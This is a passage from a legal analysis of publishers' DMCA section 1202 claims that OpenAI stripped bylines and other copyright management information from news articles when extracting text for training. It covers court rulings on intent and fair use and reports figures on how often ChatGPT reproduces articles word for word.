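| Byline | By Dana Ruiz | Yes | Usually discarded | Stored in a separate field |
| Body | Officials knew in 2021 that the water in six schools was unsafe... | No | Kept | Kept in the text field |
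| Footer | © 2023 Harbor Courier. Terms of use | Yes | Discarded | Discarded |

If the developer uses Dragnet, or uses Newspaper and saves only the text field, the training file will contain the story about the water and none of the CMI around it. But if, for example, the last paragraph reads "Dana Ruiz covers city hall for the *Courier*", her name will probably remain in the file because it is part of the article text.

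The Center for Investigative Reporting alleges that this happened to its articles. According to its complaint, Dragnet cannot extract the author and title unless they appear in the main content, and OpenAI chose not to save the authors and titles that Newspaper could have supplied.

### Is leaving something out the same as removing it?

OpenAI replies that its scripts select text to keep and do not target CMI. On this account, the scripts drop Dana Ruiz's byline for the same reason they drop the weather widget and the subscription offer. This is a fair description of the software, but it answers the question of intent better than the question of removal. Someone who crops a photograph to show only the person in the middle has removed the credit in the corner, even if they did not set out to remove it.

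An older case, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), may help OpenAI more. A photographer sued a search engine that displayed small versions of his pictures without the text that had surrounded them on his website. A federal trial court in California held that section 1202(b)(1) covered only the removal of CMI from the plaintiff's own product or original work, and the search engine had left his website unchanged. By the same logic, a program that copies the body of an article and leaves the publisher's page intact has not removed any CMI.

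Under that logic, section 1202(b)(1) would rarely apply on the internet, where a person who copies a work almost never alters the original. A pirate could download a film, delete the credits from the downloaded file and argue in defense that the studio's master copy still had them. The ruling also does not bind the courts in New York. And if OpenAI saved the whole web page before running an extractor over it, the publishers can point to a copy with CMI that OpenAI itself held, since it had the article with its byline before extraction and without it afterward.

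The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Copilot does not settle this dispute. Copilot's output was a new work because the model generated it from statistical patterns, whereas an extractor copies the reporter's own sentences into the training file from a page that carried her name. The input theory therefore starts with a copy of an existing work that had CMI attached, which the programmers could not show. The theory would probably also satisfy a strict identicality requirement, unless a court held that a missing photograph or caption made the extracted text a different work.

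If ChatGPT reproduces a *Courier* story word for word without the byline, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the output itself removes nothing. The publishers can still use the output to show that the story was probably in the training data, and the missing byline is at least consistent with its having been removed before training.

Claims about training have had mixed results. In December 2025, Judge Stein declined to dismiss the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI intentionally removed CMI, according to Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. In California, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit accusing Meta of removing CMI from art it used for training, but let the artist amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

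The day after the *GitHub* ruling, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited it in a suit by music publishers over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the judge to consider the ruling when deciding whether to grant summary judgment on the publishers' section 1202 claim. The ruling should help Anthropic against any argument that Claude removes CMI when it writes out lyrics, but it is much less helpful against an argument that Anthropic removed the songwriters' names from web pages before training Claude on them.

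## Was the removal intentional, and did it aid infringement?

Even if leaving out a byline counts as removing it, a publisher suing under section 1202(b)(1) must still prove double scienter, meaning that the defendant removed the byline intentionally and had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would aid or conceal an infringement. Early in a case, this requirement is not very hard to meet, because courts in New York tend to be lenient about allegations of what a defendant knew or intended. By summary judgment the publisher needs evidence, and most of the news cases against OpenAI have now reached that stage.

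### Which claims survived the motions to dismiss

Rakoff (2025), in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, kept only one of The Intercept's four claims, the section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI. He readily accepted the allegations of intent. The Intercept had found 6,484 of its web addresses in OpenAI's list of the main sources for WebText, and it described how OpenAI's text extraction programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, leave out bylines. It also alleged that OpenAI could have saved the authors and titles that Newspaper finds, but chose not to because it wanted the results to match Dragnet's. Rakoff allowed The Intercept to rely partly on inference because it could not see OpenAI's data.

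Rakoff found the link to infringement more difficult. The Intercept argued that the removal concealed OpenAI's own infringement, but he could not see how deleting a byline inside a private database concealed anything. The Intercept did persuade him that the removal could help ChatGPT's users infringe, because they might republish a regurgitated article that carried no sign of its owner. The Intercept's data scientist had got ChatGPT to regurgitate parts of three articles. OpenAI had also promised to cover the costs of commercial customers sued for copyright infringement, which suggested that it expected some of them to infringe.

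In April 2025 Judge Stein ruled on similar claims in the Southern District of New York's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. He allowed the section 1202(b)(1) claims of the Center for Investigative Reporting and the *Daily News* group against OpenAI to proceed, but dismissed the Times's. The Times had argued that because ChatGPT's regurgitations lacked CMI, OpenAI must have removed it before training. Stein rejected this inference because the regurgitations were only excerpts, so the training copies might have kept their CMI.

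The other two complaints fared better because they described Dragnet and Newspaper. The Center gave the most detail, alleging that these programs were publicly known to drop authors, titles and copyright notices, and that OpenAI's data scientists would have known how they worked. The Times had said only that training removed CMI "by design". Stein let it try again, and by September 2026 it was pressing a removal claim alongside the other publishers. He also let stand the removal claim of Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, in a December *Opinion and Order* (2025).

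Stein was more receptive than Rakoff to the idea that OpenAI had concealed its own infringement. He relied on *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), in which the Second Circuit held that the infringement can be the defendant's own and can already have happened. He reasoned that a reader who gets an article from ChatGPT without its CMI may not realise that OpenAI copied it.

Neither judge let any claim against Microsoft for removing CMI go ahead, because no publisher had alleged facts connecting it to the removal.

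The distribution claims under section 1202(b)(3) all failed too. The Intercept and the Center argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had passed articles stripped of CMI to each other, citing a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data". Both judges read this as a boast about what Microsoft could do without OpenAI, not as evidence that the companies had shared training sets. The Times and the *Daily News* group argued that ChatGPT distributed their articles to its users. Stein answered that excerpts were not "copies of works". He worried that otherwise anyone who quoted a few paragraphs of an article without its CMI might break the law.

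### OpenAI asks for summary judgment

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to rule for it without a trial against the Times, the *Daily News* group, the Center, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. The motion did not cover Raw Story and AlterNet because their case was still on appeal. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that at least some of the articles carried CMI and that OpenAI's scripts did not always keep it. It argues that the publishers should still lose for three reasons: OpenAI did not remove the CMI intentionally, training is fair use, and the removal concealed nothing.

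The publishers filed their own motion the same day. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, they asked Stein to reject fair use and to decide three elements of the section 1202(b)(1) claim in their favour.

The publishers were still waiting for Stein's ruling on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The parties had earlier asked to finish their written arguments on 6 November, which made a decision this year less likely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL Litigation* (2026).

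### Can a side effect be intentional?

OpenAI says its scripts were meant to collect readable text, not to remove CMI. The raw file behind a web page contains thousands of lines of code, and a model trained on it would mostly produce more code.

OpenAI argues that even if it knew the scripts would leave out bylines, that would not make the removal intentional. Section 1202(b)(1) uses "intentionally" for the removal and "reasonable grounds to know" for the infringement that follows, so Congress presumably meant two different things. A 1995 bill would have banned "knowingly" removing CMI, but Congress replaced that word with "intentionally" in the law it passed.

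The company's main authority is the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026). Three users had uploaded 337 of photographer Elliot McGucken's pictures to Shutterstock, an online marketplace for stock photos, without his permission. Shutterstock automatically strips the metadata from every image it receives. Shutterstock said it did this mainly to avoid computer viruses and to keep personal information from spreading, and McGucken did not refute this. The court upheld summary judgment against him on his section 1202 claims.

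*McGucken* binds Stein, but it is less useful to OpenAI than it first appears. The judges applied the section 1202(b)(3) test, which depends on what a distributor knew, and did not decide whether Shutterstock removed the metadata intentionally. They noted that Shutterstock admitted knowing it removed CMI from every image. McGucken lost because he had no evidence that Shutterstock knew he had not consented, or that it had reason to expect infringement.

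The facts also differ. Shutterstock received the pictures from contributors who had agreed to its terms, so it had some reason to assume they owned what they uploaded. OpenAI argues that it did not need the publishers' agreement to train on their articles because training is fair use, and it does not claim that they agreed.

OpenAI's other recent case fits its argument better. Austin Beaulier, a 3D artist, published his models under licences that generally let people reuse them on conditions such as crediting him. On one site he had added a machine-readable "NoAI" tag. He alleged that Meta downloaded the models and converted them into a format it could use for training, which kept the artwork but lost the tag, the licence and his name. Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that the court accepted that this information was CMI and that Meta had removed it. But Meta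 had converted the files to make them usable, so the loss of CMI looked like an unintended side effect. OpenAI quotes the court as saying that "retaining useful portions of information and discarding the rest" does not prove intent.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026 and gave Beaulier 21 days to amend it, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). He also dismissed the section 1202(b)(3) claim, because using the files inside Meta did not distribute them to the public. Breyer is a trial judge in California, so his ruling does not bind Stein, who had already let the Center's claim proceed on a similar allegation.

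The publishers answer that OpenAI chose not to save the authors and titles that Newspaper could have supplied. If they can prove that OpenAI's engineers made that decision, the missing bylines will look less like an accident. OpenAI could still reply that the engineers wanted uniform files and did not care whether the bylines were kept.

This reply seems to confuse intent with motive. A student who cuts the copyright page out of a textbook to make it lighter has still removed the page intentionally. In injury cases, American courts often treat people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. Rakoff seems to have understood section 1202 in a similar way. He thought a reader who stripped the CMI from a downloaded article to make it easier to read would probably not be liable, because infringement was unlikely to follow. He did not suggest that the removal was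 unintentional.

The wording of the statute supports OpenAI, since Congress must have had some reason to choose "intentionally" over "knowingly". But OpenAI's reading would excuse nearly all bulk removal, because companies rarely delete bylines for the sake of deleting them. As recently as March 2026, Bersh complained that courts were applying the intent requirement so lightly that it hardly limited the section. *Beaulier* applies the requirement much more strictly, and if Stein follows it, the input theory will fail against most developers who use ordinary extraction software.

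### If training is fair use, is there an infringement to aid?

A win for OpenAI on fair use could do nearly as much damage to the publishers' claim. Judge Vince Chhabria explained why in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), a suit by authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama language models. He had earlier let their section 1202(b)(1) claim proceed, though he thought it "a closer call" than standing. Their surviving theory was that Meta had removed CMI from the books so that Llama would be less likely to output it and reveal what Meta had trained it on.

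In June 2025 Chhabria held that Meta's copying for training was fair use on the evidence before him. Two days later he rejected the section 1202 claim as well. His reasoning was short:

1. Section 1202(b)(1) applies only if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that removing CMI would aid or conceal an infringement.
2. Under the Copyright Act, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright".
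3. Meta's copying was a fair use.
4. Removing the CMI therefore could not have furthered an infringement.

He also thought it would make little sense for Congress to protect fair users from infringement suits and then expose them to section 1202 claims because they had "removed some boilerplate". Some violations of the section are crimes, and he found it inconceivable that Congress meant to punish people for facilitating a lawful use.

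The plaintiffs had relied on *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group*, a 2015 ruling in which a New Jersey federal court allowed a section 1202(b) claim over CMI removed for a fair use. The court reasoned in part that the section does not require an infringement to take place. Chhabria agreed, but thought this missed the point. Someone who strips a photographer's credit to help a friend sell pirated prints might be liable even if the friend never sells one. But if the friend's plan is lawful, there is no infringement to help with, whether or not the friend carries it out.

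This is convincing. It also takes much of the force out of Bersh's objection that section 1202 has no fair use defence.

The publishers mainly answer that training on their articles is not fair use. In October they asked Stein not to rule that it was. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports their argument that the AI companies want to be free to copy entire articles. They also quote Chhabria's suggestion that news articles may be more vulnerable than other works to competition from AI-generated text, though he ruled for Meta on what PPC Land calls a thin record.

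On 3 September, the day before the motions, the US government filed a statement supporting OpenAI on fair use. The Third Circuit ruled in 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a dispute over a legal research tool trained on summaries of court rulings. Neither that decision nor Chhabria's binds a judge in New York.

OpenAI calls text extraction "an essential step of the pretraining process" to show that it served a lawful purpose. If the publishers defeat the fair use defense and the training is found to infringe copyright, they could argue that OpenAI has admitted extraction made the infringement possible. OpenAI would have to answer that extracting the text was essential but losing the bylines was not, since it could have trained a model on articles with their bylines attached. That is probably true, but it would weaken the claim that the bylines disappeared only because the process required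 it.

A fair use ruling for OpenAI wouldn't necessarily end the claim either. A blogger who gets ChatGPT to reproduce a long article and then posts it may infringe copyright even if OpenAI trained the model lawfully. The government seems to leave room for this. It argues that courts should judge each use separately and not treat copying for training like public outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. This theory of infringement by users persuaded Rakoff, and OpenAI needs a separate argument to defeat it.

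The publishers might also point to an earlier infringement. OpenAI obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence limited to non-commercial language research, education and technology development. Even if training on them was fair use, the Times could argue that acquiring them was not. But removing CMI could not have helped OpenAI get articles it already had, so the Times would have to show that the removal concealed how OpenAI got them. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs faced a similar problem. Chhabria wrote that even if Meta had unlawfully shared their books with other computers while downloading them, nothing suggested that leaving the CMI in place would have exposed the sharing.

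### Would the CMI have warned anyone?

The publishers' remaining theory requires that ChatGPT regurgitate an article and that it would also have printed the CMI if OpenAI had kept it in the training data. It also requires that the user would have learned something from the CMI, and that OpenAI had reason to foresee all this when it removed the CMI.

OpenAI attacks the first step with numbers. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and, by OpenAI's account, found only 24 verbatim regurgitations of the publishers' articles. OpenAI also reports the rates that the publishers' own experts found:

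| Whose expert | Regurgitation rate | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
| The Times and *Daily News* group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |

The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. Even the longer one might not be enough to infringe the copyright in a whole article.

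Some of the publishers' experts also tried to force regurgitation, using models that aren't available to the public and more than 250 million prompts. OpenAI says they got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, so 2.6% would still be about 157,000.

Tiny rates can also add up at ChatGPT's scale. Ziff Davis alleges that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by April 2025. If each had one conversation a week and OpenAI's rate held, ChatGPT would produce about 960 verbatim regurgitations a week. That would show that regurgitation happens, but not that OpenAI should have expected it to lead to infringement.

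OpenAI argues that users can usually tell where regurgitated text came from without CMI. Its expert reviewed 68 alleged regurgitations, drawn from 108 million conversations, and concluded that the source would have been obvious in 63 of them. OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts triggered regurgitation by putting the title, the author's name or some of the article into their prompts. A user who pastes in half of a *Mother Jones* story and asks for the rest already knows the source.

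The publishers can best respond to these figures by pointing to timing. Liability under the statute depends on what OpenAI had reason to know when it removed the CMI, and it built WebText by 2019. OpenAI has since added safeguards against regurgitation, so recent conversations may be weak evidence of what it should have expected from a model without them. Rakoff made a similar point about timing in The Intercept's favour. When OpenAI argued that it learned about regurgitation only after building the training sets, he replied that it had allegedly kept using the same methods to build new ones.

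The publishers have more trouble showing that ChatGPT would have printed the CMI if OpenAI had left it in. OpenAI says the publishers' experts assert this without an experiment or published study to support it. The idea is plausible, since Copilot allegedly reproduced some copyright notices from its training code. But a copyright notice at the top of a software file appears in almost the same words in thousands of other files, whereas a reporter's byline has to match a particular story. The obvious test would be to train two small models on the same articles, one with bylines and one without, and check whether the first outputs the right byline when it repeats a passage.

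The publishers do not have to prove that any user infringed. But Rakoff quoted a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision requiring evidence that future infringement is "likely, albeit not certain", not just the possibility that exists whenever someone removes CMI. A few dozen regurgitations in more than 100 million conversations probably do not meet that standard, especially if the source of most of them would have been obvious. Unless Stein finds that training itself infringed their copyrights, the publishers may struggle to identify an infringement that the missing bylines helped anyone commit or hide.
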